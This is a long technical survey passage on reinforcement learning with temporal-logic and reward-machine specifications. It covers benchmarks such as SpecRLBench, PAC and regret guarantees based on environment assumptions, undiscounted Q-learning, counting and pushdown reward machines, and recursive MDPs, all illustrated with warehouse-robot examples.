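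The largest test of AutoSpec used mazes of 100 rooms with randomly placed walls and targets. DiRL alone levelled off at a success rate of about 20%, and with AutoSpec it reached about 60%. The average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds because AutoSpec trained four to seven extra edges per maze. The results come from five random seeds. Each success rate is the product of the success rates for individual edges, each estimated from 1,000 trial runs.

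AutoSpec can make rare successes common, but it needs some successful runs to learn from, and the robot has to find the first by itself. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired AutoSpec with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges at once, the robot never succeeded on several edges in a 100-room maze, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

### Formulas the robot has not seen before

All these methods train for one formula or a fixed set of them. A manager who changes the robot's orders every morning would rather train it once on many formulas and then give it new ones. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, tested how well this works. Their benchmark has 19 variants of its environments, including grids of letters, floors with coloured zones and a robot arm. Some variants limit what the robot can sense, and others have moving zones. In the main comparison, they trained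 five methods on LTL formulas of certain types, then tested them on formulas of the same types and on more complex ones. Each success rate below averages five training runs with 100 trials each:

| Method | What the policy receives | Letters: familiar, new | Zones: familiar, new | Arm: familiar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the rest of the formula | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.04 | 0.37, 0.00 |
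| GCRL-LTL | subgoals chosen by a search heuristic | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.85, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | a learned summary of the automaton | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL, the method that gives its policy the least information, did best. A likely reason is that new formulas usually consist of familiar subgoals, so a policy that receives one subgoal at a time rarely gets an unfamiliar input. The same research group produced GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. Like the other methods, GenZ-LTL often took more steps than necessary.

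Objectives that never end were harder. For these, Guo and colleagues counted how often the robot made progress and how often it broke a safety rule. On the letter grid, with formulas that required returning to several letters forever and avoiding others, GCRL-LTL broke a rule in 56% of trials, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that GenZ-LTL handles safety explicitly, while the other two rely on a threshold that is hard to set for every formula.

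They also placed policies trained for a single robot in environments with several robots. On tasks where the robots had to be in the same zone at the same time, even GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 69% of trials. None of the three methods tested there lets the robots communicate, so a robot cannot wait for another that is late.

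## Use facts about the environment, or give up the deadline

Shaping can speed up learning, but a designer still won't know when to stop. A designer who wants to keep F dock or G F shelfA exactly as written can either supply a fact about the environment that rules out arbitrarily rare events, which restores a PAC guarantee, or let the learner run without a fixed number of samples and accept convergence in the limit. Most of the research is on reachability, because the other omega-regular objectives reduce to it.

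### The minimum transition probability

The simplest such fact is a lower bound p > 0 on the probability of every possible move. In 2014, Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues published a PAC algorithm for reachability that uses this bound. According to Perez and colleagues, the 2014 paper also describes how to extend the algorithm to LTL.

Knowing p lets the learner draw conclusions from failures. If a working lever succeeds with probability at least p, then it fails n times in a row with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, the learner can conclude that a lever never works after 459 failed pulls, with a 1% risk of being wrong. With p = 0.001, it needs 4,603. The learner can use the same test to decide whether a set of states in which it keeps circling is an end component or has an exit that it has not yet seen.

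Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, say that earlier algorithms of this kind could need longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states. Their own algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) learn any LTL objective using a known lower bound p and a simulator that can start from any state. They write that without such a bound, even infinite data cannot verify an LTL formula. Taken literally, this is too strong, because in infinitely many trials every possible move occurs with probability 1. But a move may first occur arbitrarily late, so no finite amount of data is enough to verify the formula.

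Reading p off a simulator's code is easy. In a physical warehouse, p has to cover every possible move, including ones nobody has thought of, such as the collapse of a badly stacked pallet. A manufacturer's figure for the levers is therefore not enough.

A map of the possible moves, without their probabilities, helps less. Suppose each lever can open either door. When the left lever works, it opens the dock door nine times out of ten and the trapdoor otherwise, and the right lever does the reverse. In a second environment, the levers swap roles. The map is the same for both, so if the levers rarely work, the earlier argument still applies and no number of pulls fixed in advance is enough. But the map does give the learner a valid stopping rule. Because the map shows which end components exist, the learner can keep sampling until its estimates are precise enough. Ashok and colleagues also cover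 this case.

### How soon a run shows its long-run behaviour

The designer may know a mixing time instead of the rarest move. A mixing time is a number of steps T after which what a policy has achieved is close to what it will achieve in the long run.

An early example is the algorithm that Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published in 2014. Perez and colleagues say that it needs a map of the possible moves. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe it as a finite-horizon algorithm that needs more samples as the horizon grows. These descriptions are compatible because the learner can use the map to find the accepting end components, and a mixing time turns the task of reaching them into one with a finite horizon. Voloshin and colleagues object that mixing times depend on the environment in such complicated ways that calculating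 them is impractical, if not impossible.

Perez and colleagues use a related quantity that needs no map. A robot that follows a memoryless policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that set. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot visits every state of such a set twice within T steps. By then it has visited every state that it will keep returning to. An environment's T is the largest recurrence time of any deterministic memoryless policy.

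A designer who knows T can easily evaluate a single policy by repeatedly running it for T steps and checking whether the loop at the end satisfies the objective. With ε = 0.05, about 600 runs are enough to estimate the policy's success probability to within 0.1, with 90% confidence.

Finding a good policy takes much more. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state is certain to lead to success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps, updates its counts and repeats. If the policy is bad, the robot is likely to take one of these rarely tried actions, so the algorithm soon corrects the policy. It stops when the policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps.

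One test used a small grid where a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19 for ε = 0.05. With these values, the formula sets k to about 71 million samples for every state and action. This guarantees with 90% confidence that the policy is within 6ε = 0.3 of the best value. Training took about 40 minutes, and every observed policy was optimal. In another test, a much smaller k was typically enough.

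A designer who knows only p can calculate an upper bound on T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p^|S|).

On that grid the smallest transition probability is 0.2, and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. So knowing p is enough in principle, but knowing T directly is far more useful. T is also harder to learn, because an engineer who has watched similar robots may know how quickly competent ones settle into a routine, but T has to cover incompetent ones too.

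### How far away the target is

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, require a fact about good policies only. A policy's expected conditional distance is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as zero. An environment's distance is the smallest such distance among its best policies. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, which extends the idea to games, averages over successful runs only. If a policy reaches the dock after 40 steps half the time and otherwise never reaches it, its distance is 20 by the first definition and 40 by the second.

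With the second definition, the earlier cut-off of 2(L + 1)/ε is 420 steps when L = 20 and ε = 0.1. The cut-off works because, by Markov's inequality, if successful runs take 21 steps on average, at most one in twenty of them can take longer than 420. Stopping those runs therefore lowers the success probability by at most 0.05.

The number of samples is finite but may be very large. For 12 states, four actions and a horizon of 420, the ORLC bound given earlier is about 4 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for the games algorithm grows with L⁷/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand.

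Svoboda and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the distance, even if the robot has a choice in only one state. They also show that the distance can be huge even when no single move is rare. Suppose a corridor has seven places, and each attempt to advance works with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends the robot back to the start. Reaching the end takes more than a million steps on average.

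They argue that their parameter, unlike p or T, involves no assumption about the environment, because the user can choose it. If the chosen limit is too low, the learner still returns a near-best policy among those whose distance is within the limit. In the earlier choice between jumping a gap and pushing at a stuck door, suppose the jump works with probability 0.6 and each push with probability 0.001. Pushing always succeeds eventually but takes 1,000 steps on average, so with a limit of 20 the learner will in effect choose the jump. That is the right choice if the manager wants the robot at the dock soon or not at all, but if the manager wants F dock, the jump's probability of success is 0.4 below the best possible. The guarantee always holds for policies within the limit, but whether it covers the original objective still depends on the environment. In a later paper, Palasamudram and colleagues,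 who include all three authors, list the distance among the parameters that are typically unknown.

It may still be the easiest of these facts to judge. A manager who knows nothing about the rarest event in his warehouse may know that any robot that reaches the dock does so within a few minutes.

In a game, the limit also has to allow for an opponent who stalls. Suppose a robot can take a route that works with probability 0.9, or let an opponent who wants to keep it out choose between two doors. The first door lets the robot through with probability 0.8 and otherwise shuts it out for good. The second opens with probability 0.001 at each attempt, so it eventually opens. The opponent should choose the first door, but if play stops after 100 steps, the second looks better to him because it will have opened only about 10% of the time. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability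 Objectives* shows that five natural definitions of distance give at most 2 for this game, which would make the limit far too short. The paper instead finds the distance for the robot's quickest best reply to each of the opponent's strategies, and takes the largest, which is 1,001.

### Recurrence with a constraint

For recurrence objectives, the bounds on sample complexity are now almost exact. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study tasks such as "maximise the probability of visiting shelf A forever, while visiting the charging station forever with probability at least 0.9". If the simulator can start from any state, their algorithm needs about

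1/p + B/ε²

samples for each state and action, up to constants and logarithms. Here p is a lower bound on the probability of any possible move inside an end component. B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the robot reaches the states that it will keep visiting, whichever deterministic memoryless policy it follows. With p = 0.01, B = 50 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 20,000. The bound of Voloshin and colleagues has |S|²B/ε⁴ as its second term, which is more than a billion for 12 states.

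Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, even without a constraint. The 1/p term is there because a robot may settle down quickly even when one of its possible moves is rare. For example, suppose the left room gives permanent access to shelf A with probability 0.5. In the right room, the robot can leave the shelf and must then try a door that lets it back in with probability β. The left room is the better choice if β is zero, but if β is even slightly above zero, the robot can keep returning to the shelf forever, so the right room succeeds with certainty. Every policy settles down within two steps, so B is small, but the learner still needs about 1/β tries to notice that the door opens. Reachability doesn't need this extra term because a rare move to the target makes the robot take longer to settle, which B already reflects.

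A constraint also changes the form of the best policy. Suppose a leap from the hall lands at the shelf or in the pit with equal probability, and the manager tolerates the pit in at most 10% of runs. The robot should then leap in exactly 20% of runs. To do this, it has to toss a coin once, before the run starts, and stick to the result. If it tossed a coin at every step, it would sooner or later leap in every run.

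### An interval in place of a promise

A learner that lacks such facts can at least report how much it knows. Palasamudram and colleagues compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the best probability of success. They lower the observed frequency of each move by a statistical margin, then count the leftover probability as failure in L and as success in U.

Suppose the robot has tried a shortcut 1,000 times, reaching the shelf 700 times and the pit 300 times. With 99% confidence for each estimate, the margin is about 0.05, so L is 0.65 and U is 0.75. Now suppose it has pulled a lever 1,000 times without result. L is 0 and U is 1, so the interval is valid but gives the manager no information. U is 1 because the lever might still work with some small probability, and the robot could keep pulling it forever.

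The interval's whole width comes from not knowing how small a working lever's success probability can be. If someone guarantees that it is at least 0.01, a working lever would fail a thousand times in a row with probability at most about 4 in 100,000, so after that many failures the learner can treat the lever as dead and lower U to 0.

The lower bound for the short cut doesn't require such a fact, because it is calculated as if everything the robot has not seen leads to failure. It would require one if the learner had merged several states into an end component because it had seen no way out of them. A lower bound of 0.65 is enough for a manager who only wants a policy that works at least 60% of the time.

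### Guessing the minimum probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues turn the PAC algorithms that need p into a learning algorithm that doesn't. In stage k, the learner assumes that the minimum transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both its tolerance and its permitted failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. It then takes as many samples as a PAC guarantee would require under that assumption and returns a policy.

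If the true minimum is 0.01, the assumption is false for the first six stages and true from stage 7 on, when the guess is 1/128. The learner isn't told when this happens and behaves the same way before and after. Once the guess is low enough, the policy returned in stage k is within 1/2ᵏ of the best value with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The rest of the proof works as it does for Le and colleagues' series of discounted problems. The tolerance eventually falls below the gap between the best value and the next best, and the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner eventually returns only best policies. This is stronger than convergence in the limit, which would allow the learner to keep returning slightly worse policies. Progress here depends on properties of the environment instead of the series of discount factors that Le and colleagues' algorithm uses.

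In the four-state warehouse from earlier, the rarest move has probability 0.1, and the long way, the short cut and waiting succeed with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0. The tolerance falls below the gap of 0.2 in stage 3, and the guess is low enough in stage 4. From then on, failures become rapidly less likely, and the chance of any failure from stage 10 onwards is at most 1 in 512. But a designer needs to know the probabilities to work this out. The general lower bound on the gap, which uses only the number of states and actions and the fact that all probabilities are multiples of 0.1, is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. A designer who relied on that bound would have to wait until stage 112.

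In practice, the learner finds the right policy much sooner. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version with some practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. In the median case, the policy's success rate reached its final level at stage 2. In one benchmark, the dining philosophers, the bounds L and U only began to close around stage 16, so the learner had found a best policy long before it could have shown that the policy was good.

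### Q-learning without a discount factor

The staged learner has to estimate the probability of every move. Quasar, the algorithm in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, stores one value, Q(s, a), for each state and action. On a benchmark with 27,766 states, Quasar stores about 46,000 numbers, compared with up to 1.3 billion for a full table of moves.

Quasar is Q-learning with the discount factor removed. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and the value of states from which the robot can never reach the target at 0. Whenever action a takes the robot from s to s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards the highest value available in s′.

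Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks the errors in the estimates. Quasar has no discounting, but its runs end, and this turns out to have the same effect. Let T_s be the expected number of steps until the run ends if the robot starts in s and delays the end as long as it can. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so the average of T over the next states is at most T_s − 1. If one divides the error in each state by its T_s, a full round of exact updates therefore shrinks the largest error by at least the factor

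1 − 1/T_max,

where T_max is the largest T_s. If T_max is 100, the factor is 0.99, just as for a discount factor of 0.99. The designer does not have to know T_max. The learner sees samples instead of exact averages, but the resulting noise cancels out in the long run if its updates become smaller at a suitable rate.

All this requires T_max to be finite, so there must be no end component outside the final states. The hall in the four-state warehouse violates this condition because the robot can wait there forever, so a training run might never end. Even with perfect estimates, a robot that always picks an action with the highest value might wait forever, because waiting in the hall has the same value, 0.9, as taking the long way.

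The standard remedy is to merge each maximal end component into one state, which the paper did for three of the nine benchmarks before training. Merging requires knowing which moves are possible, so although Quasar's guarantee needs no number from the designer, in general it does need this partial knowledge of the environment. The paper calls this requirement the most pressing problem to solve next.

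One version of Quasar, which replays each run from the last step to the first, estimated the best success probability to within 0.01 on all nine benchmarks. In 36 hours per run, the staged algorithm managed this on only two, with 28 million and 930 million samples, where Quasar needed 5 and 7.

These two numbers overstate Quasar's advantage. On six of the nine benchmarks, including both of these, the best success probability is 1. Quasar's first update of each value overwrites it, so replaying one successful run backwards sets the estimate at the start to 1, even if the true probability is 0.1. On the two benchmarks where the best probability is close to one half, Quasar needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples. The comparison also judges the staged algorithm by the midpoint between L and U, although its policy may be right while the interval is still wide. Quasar is clearly faster, but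 five samples is not a realistic figure for tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Without replaying backwards, information about success at the target spreads back towards the start only slowly. On a benchmark whose target is 76 steps away, the estimate was still completely wrong after 280 million samples, even though every run had reached the target.

### Regret: the total cost of learning

If a robot learns on the warehouse floor, its manager may care about how well it does along the way. Regret measures this. If the robot uses policy π_k in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

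R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)).

For LTL objectives, Majumdar and colleagues give the first algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of K, so the average regret per episode goes to zero.

In each episode, the learner works out which transition probabilities are consistent with its data, assumes the most favourable ones, and follows the policy that is best under them. This optimism makes it try actions it knows little about. Each episode has a deadline, which stops the learner from waiting forever for something that will not happen. The learner sets the deadline so that, under the favourable assumptions, the chance of failing to reach the target in time is small. This chance might be 10% in episode 100 and 1% in episode 10,000.

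The algorithm needs a lower bound on the minimum transition probability, which the designer still has to find. For general LTL objectives, it first uses this bound to learn which transitions are possible.

Once the average regret falls below ε, the designer can stop and pick one of the policies used so far at random, and its expected value will be within ε of the best. But the latest policy may still be bad. A learner could use a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, and these episodes would add at most √K to the regret over K episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore call regret guarantees significantly weaker than their own. That is true in the limit, but before then the regret guarantee is stronger, because Majumdar and colleagues give an explicit bound for every K, while the staged algorithm has no guarantee at any stage that the designer can identify.

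However, the explicit bound is loose. For five states, two actions, δ = 0.1 and deadlines of up to 100 steps, its largest term exceeds the trivial bound of 1 per episode for the first 67 million episodes. In a gridworld experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' algorithm.

Regret also leaves out most of the damage. When the robot falls into the pit, the algorithm puts it back at the start and continues the same episode. It may fall ten times before it reaches the target, but the episode adds at most 1 to the regret. A manager who pays for repairs should count the falls separately.

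### When the assumption is wrong

A designer can usually tell from the data that an assumption is slightly wrong, but often not that it is badly wrong. Suppose the designer assumes that every possible move has a probability of at least p = 0.01. If some move has a true probability of 0.005, the learner has about a 10% chance of missing it in 459 trials. But the move will appear about 50 times in 10,000 trials, when the assumption implies at least about 100, so the designer can see the error. If the true probability is one in a million, the move will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 trials, and the data will look as if it were impossible. But a fleet of 50 robots that each make 20,000 such trials a day will encounter it about once a day.

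The limit on distance behaves the same way. Suppose again that each push at the door works with probability 0.001, with L = 20 and a horizon of 420 steps. About a third of the pushing runs succeed before the cut-off, and about 45% of these successes come in the second half of the run. If successful runs took 20 steps on average, fewer than 10% could come so late, so the 45% is a clear warning that they take longer. But if each push works with probability one in a million, only one run in about 2,400 succeeds, and pushing looks hopeless.

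| Assumption | Sign that it is wrong | When there is no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible move has probability at least p | a move occurs clearly less often than p | the move never occurs in training |
| Runs show their long-run behaviour within T steps | longer test runs settle into different loops | the change comes later than the longest test run |
| The target is at most L steps away on average | many successes come close to the cut-off | almost no run succeeds before the cut-off |
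| The robot cannot postpone the end forever | runs reach the step limit | the robot explores at random and soon leaves the loop by chance |

The last sign may appear only after training. In the hall, a robot that picks actions at random soon stops waiting, so every training run ends. The trained robot may still wait forever, so the designer should also test it without random actions.

He can protect himself by choosing cautious values, but the amount of extra experience the learner then needs varies. If he sets p ten times lower, the learner needs ten times as many pulls to declare a lever dead. On a grid with 12 states, the same change raises the calculated bound on the recurrence time by a factor of 10¹². For the grid, he does better to estimate the recurrence time directly and test the estimate with much longer runs.

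## Specify tasks that need unbounded counting or nesting

If the robot's battery holds at most 100 units, a reward machine for the battery demand needs 101 memory states for the charge levels 0 to 100, plus one to record a violation. The machine needs a counter or a stack only if the charge can grow without limit.

A finite machine is always enough, however, over a fixed number of steps H. A robot that gains at most one unit per step cannot hold more than 1,000 units after 1,000 steps, so 1,001 charge levels cover every case. The same holds for any task, because there are only finitely many histories of at most H steps and a machine can have a separate state for each. Most training runs end after a fixed number of steps anyway, and under the continuity condition later steps hardly affect the score.

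For such tasks, a richer language makes the specification shorter and gives the learner structure to exploit. Suppose the robot must walk up to 20 steps to find a lost parcel and then return by the same route. With four directions there are about 1.5 trillion routes, and a finite-state machine needs a state for each, while a machine with a stack needs only four states in total.

Long specifications are also a problem for tasks that need only finite memory. If the robot must visit ten shelves in any order, a reward machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of shelves the robot may already have visited. Because the amount to learn grows exponentially with the number of unordered subtasks, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proposes three extensions of reward machines.

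### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to a reward machine. Each transition depends on the automaton's state, the current label, and whether each counter is zero. The transition moves the automaton to a new state, adds a fixed integer to each counter, and gives a reward. No counter can fall below zero. For the battery, one counter holding the current charge is enough.

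In one example, a robot has to keep visiting a cell marked A until its letter changes to B, which happens after N visits. It must then visit B, and then visit C exactly N times. A counting automaton with two non-final states handles every N. It counts up at A and down at C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero.

The product MDP now combines the robot's location with the automaton's state and all its counter values. If a run lasts at most H steps and each step adds at most c to a counter, no counter can exceed cH. The product is then finite, and Q-learning converges in the limit as usual.

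Bester and colleagues also extend the counterfactual updates of Toro Icarte and colleagues to counters, so each move updates the learner's estimates for every charge level. This still converges in the limit, but it takes a lot of computation with several counters. With two counters that each run from 0 to 200, the learner would update its estimates for about 40,000 combinations at every step. *About Time* (2025), which adds clocks to reward machines, limits the updates to clock values near the actual one, typically less than 5 units away.

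In experiments, agents needed fewer samples with counting automata than with reward machines. On a letter task like the one above, an agent using a single counting automaton learned all values of N, while the reward-machine methods had to train a separate policy for each N. In a second task, an office robot had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee per recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed two counters and three non-final states, however many letters there were. The reward machine grew with the maximum number of letters, and agents using it took longer to converge.

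The advantage in the letter task came from learning all values of N at once, so it doesn't show that counters themselves make learning faster. Over a fixed horizon, a designer could write out the counter values as ordinary memory states, and counterfactual updates on the resulting reward machine would be the same. Bester and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly on a task that required no counting.

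### Why two counters can imitate any program

A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer program, has a finite control and an unbounded tape of symbols, and works at one position on the tape at a time. Two counters can do the same job:

1. **Two stacks replace the tape.** One stack holds everything to the left of the current position and the other holds everything to the right. Moving along the tape means taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other.
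2. **A number replaces each stack.** If the symbols are digits, adding a 5 to the stack 372 gives 3725. This means multiplying by ten and adding 5. A counter can do this with a helper: subtract 1 from the first counter and add 10 to the helper until the first is empty, then add 5. Two stacks and a helper require three counters.
3. **One number replaces all three counters.** The number 2ⁱ · 3ʲ · 5ᵏ stores the counter values i, j and k. Doubling it adds 1 to i, halving it subtracts 1, and i is zero exactly when the number is odd. A second counter serves as the helper for this arithmetic.

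*A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025) adds the caveat that inputs and outputs must be properly encoded. A counting automaton can do this for its input by encoding each label as it arrives.

The construction requires a very large number of counter updates between one step of the robot and the next. Bester and colleagues allow these silent updates, but their bound of cH on the counter values holds only if the automaton makes one update per step. A designer therefore cannot have both the full power of two counters and the small product that follows from this bound.

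Bester and colleagues say that their automata can express any reward function that corresponds to a recursively enumerable language. A language here is a set of label sequences, and it is recursively enumerable if some program eventually accepts exactly the sequences in the set. The program may run forever on other sequences, which is a problem because a reward function has to give the robot a number at every step. Bester's master's thesis, also called *Counting Reward Automata* (2024), makes the narrower claim that the automata cover all decidable languages, for which some program always halts with the right answer.

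### Variables instead of counters

Counting automata still need a finite list of possible labels. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, instead use formulas with variables, which can store whatever number the robot observes. In their main test, the robot reads a number N between 1 and 10 at cell A, then has to visit B, then C, and then D N times. They gave the counting automata labels only for numbers up to 3, so the automata failed for larger N. Their method learned the task for all ten values. For N up to 3, it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning with a counting automaton but slower than counterfactual Q-learning.

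Donnelly and colleagues also claim that variables can make a specification much shorter. Suppose the robot should go to C if it has seen fewer than M orders and to D otherwise. A formula can compare the two numbers directly. They argue that a counting automaton needs M states or M counters, because it can only test whether a counter is zero. But the automaton needs only one counter if it counts down. The first order sets the counter to M − 1, and each later order subtracts 1 until it reaches zero. After the first order, the counter is zero exactly when the robot has seen at least M orders.

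Stored values can make the number of memory states infinite. Donnelly and colleagues point out that tabular Q-learning then has no general convergence guarantee, and they kept that number finite in their experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) avoids this problem by extending only the conditions on transitions, which can refer directly to the environment's state. Its machines have finitely many states, so they cannot store an unbounded count.

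### Adding a stack

The pushdown reward machines of Varricchione and colleagues have a finite set of states and one stack. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the current label and the top stack symbol. It gives a reward and can replace the top symbol with a string, which may be empty. For the lost parcel, the machine puts each move of the outward journey on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. The robot gets a reward of 1 for returning to the start and −1 for a wrong move, which ends the task.

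A policy that sees the whole stack may need an enormous table. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top k symbols. For routes of up to 20 steps in four directions, the size of the table is multiplied by these factors:

| What the policy sees | Factor |
|---|---|
| Top symbol | 5 |
| Top two symbols | 21 |
| Whole stack | about 1.5 trillion |

With g ≥ 2 different symbols and one new symbol per step, letting the policy see the whole stack multiplies the size of the table by a factor that grows like gⁿ over n steps. If the policy sees only the top k symbols, the factor grows like gᵏ. With one kind of symbol, as for the battery, seeing the whole stack multiplies the table by only n + 1.

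In the lost parcel example, the robot only has to know its next move, so seeing the top symbol of the stack is enough. A robot that has to plan ahead needs to see more of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a stack that lists rooms to clean, each needing different supplies. A robot that sees the whole list can collect all the supplies in one trip.

In a simple test case of this kind, the stack holds one to five paint stains and the robot requests soap. Requesting i units costs i/(i + 1), so five units cost 0.83 in one request but 2.5 in five separate ones. A robot that sees only the top symbol cannot tell one stain from five. Performance improved with each additional symbol the robot could see, and only the robot that saw all five learned the best policy.

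Varricchione and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for showing an agent only the top k symbols of the stack. If all situations with the same location, machine state and top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions, the agent can do as well as if it saw the whole stack. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it would be enough for all these situations to share at least one best action. In the lost-parcel task, for example, the agent only needs to see the top symbol, but with discounting the task fails the condition because a situation with 20 moves left on the way back has a lower value than one with two moves left.

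### Experiments with stacks

Varricchione and colleagues tested the parcel task, with a treasure in place of the parcel, in mazes of three sizes:

| Method | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, policy sees the top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, policy sees everything | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, ordinary Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

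The first two rows show how much a smaller table helps. The comparison with counters is less fair. The counting automaton stored the route as a number in base 4, and because it can only add fixed amounts, recording one move could take exponentially many updates. Training runs also had a clock-time limit, so the counter-based learners probably stopped before they had enough experience. Their policies also received the full counter values, while the best stack-based policy received only the one symbol it needed.

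On a letter task where one counter is enough, counterfactual learning with a counting automaton did about as well as the policy given the top of the stack, though its results varied more. The published version of the paper adds counterfactual updates for stacks, using stack contents the learner has already encountered.

In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, some robots trained with four deliveries per run and then had to make eight. Those that used a version of Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method eventually made all eight consistently. The stack probably helped because the policy's input for the next delivery is the same however many others are waiting below it.

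In another test, with continuous movement, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then, in reverse order, touch an "even" or "odd" ball for each. With a pushdown reward machine, it succeeded consistently from about the twentieth training episode on the larger map. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has its own learned memory, did not learn the task on that map. However, that agent had to discover the rule from rewards alone, while the first received it as part of its state. The result therefore shows the benefit of giving the agent the specification, but it is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of memory.

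### Environments that call one another

Nesting can also be part of the environment. For example, a robot might unpack cartons that contain smaller cartons, which may contain still smaller ones. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, model such tasks with recursive MDPs. A recursive MDP has finitely many components, each like an ordinary MDP with entries and exits. A component can also contain boxes, each representing a call to another component or to the same one.

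When the robot enters a box, the box goes on a stack of pending calls, and the robot continues at the entry of the called component. When the robot reaches an exit, the top box comes off the stack and the robot continues from that box. If no call is pending, the run ends instead. A complete state consists of the robot's position and the whole stack, so there can be infinitely many states.

Letting one component call another makes a description shorter even if no component can call itself. If the first component requires one action, and each later one calls the previous component twice and adds one action, then twenty components describe a task of 2²⁰ − 1 actions. An ordinary MDP needs about a million states to describe the same task.

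The number of exits makes a large difference. With a single exit, a component returns no information, and the best way to unpack a carton does not depend on how many others are waiting. Suppose that opening a carton gives a reward of −1 and that with probability 0.3 it contains two more cartons. The expected total reward x then satisfies x = −1 + 0.3 · 2x, which does not involve the stack and gives x = −2.5.

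With two exits, say "intact" and "damaged", how carefully the robot should work depends on what happens after the return. It should work more slowly if one damaged item cancels a large order than if the customer doesn't mind damage. The best action can therefore depend on the entire stack.

Recursive MDPs can also express the battery demand. Adding a unit of charge is a call and using one is a return, so the stack height equals the charge. The robot may be somewhere else by the time it uses the unit, so the component needs an exit for each possible location.

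### Undecidable but PAC-learnable

Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every recursive MDP and every threshold D, whether some policy has an expected total reward above D. This is true even if every policy terminates after a finite expected number of steps.

The proof uses the stack to make the robot commit to a list of actions before it sees any of their results. At its only choice point, the robot can call a box for any action of the blind robot described earlier, and each call brings it back to the same choice point one level deeper. These calls store a list of actions on the stack, starting with the one to be carried out last. When the robot chooses "start", the calls return one after another, and each return carries out one action on the list. The exit represents the blind robot's current state, and chance determines the next exit. Each call also has a small probability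 of ending the run without reward, so runs don't go on forever. Madani, Hanks and Condon had already shown that the threshold problem is undecidable for blind robots whose runs can end in this way.

Yet Hahn and colleagues also prove that the best value is PAC-learnable if the designer knows enough about the environment. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Termination:** there is a bound on the expected length of a run, whichever policy the robot follows.
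- **Falling stack height:** the expected height of the stack after k steps is at most c₀ − μR, where R is the expected number of those steps during which the run is still going. The designer knows c₀ and μ.
- **Bounded value:** every policy's expected total reward is between −b and b, for a known b.

All three must also hold if the transition probabilities are slightly different, because the learner has only estimates of them. For example, if each carton contains two more with probability 0.49, the robot opens 50 cartons on average, but raising the probability to 0.5 makes the expected number infinite.

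The height of the stack cannot be negative, so the second condition limits the expected length of a run to c₀/μ steps. With c₀ = 2 and μ = 0.1, this is 20 steps, and by Markov's inequality at most one run in 100 lasts longer than 2,000 steps. Hahn and colleagues cut runs off after about c₀b/(με) steps, which is also 2,000 if b = 10 and ε = 0.1, and show that the cutoff changes the value by only about ε. The result is a finite MDP, for which PAC algorithms exist. But its states include the contents of the stack, so it may be far too large to use.

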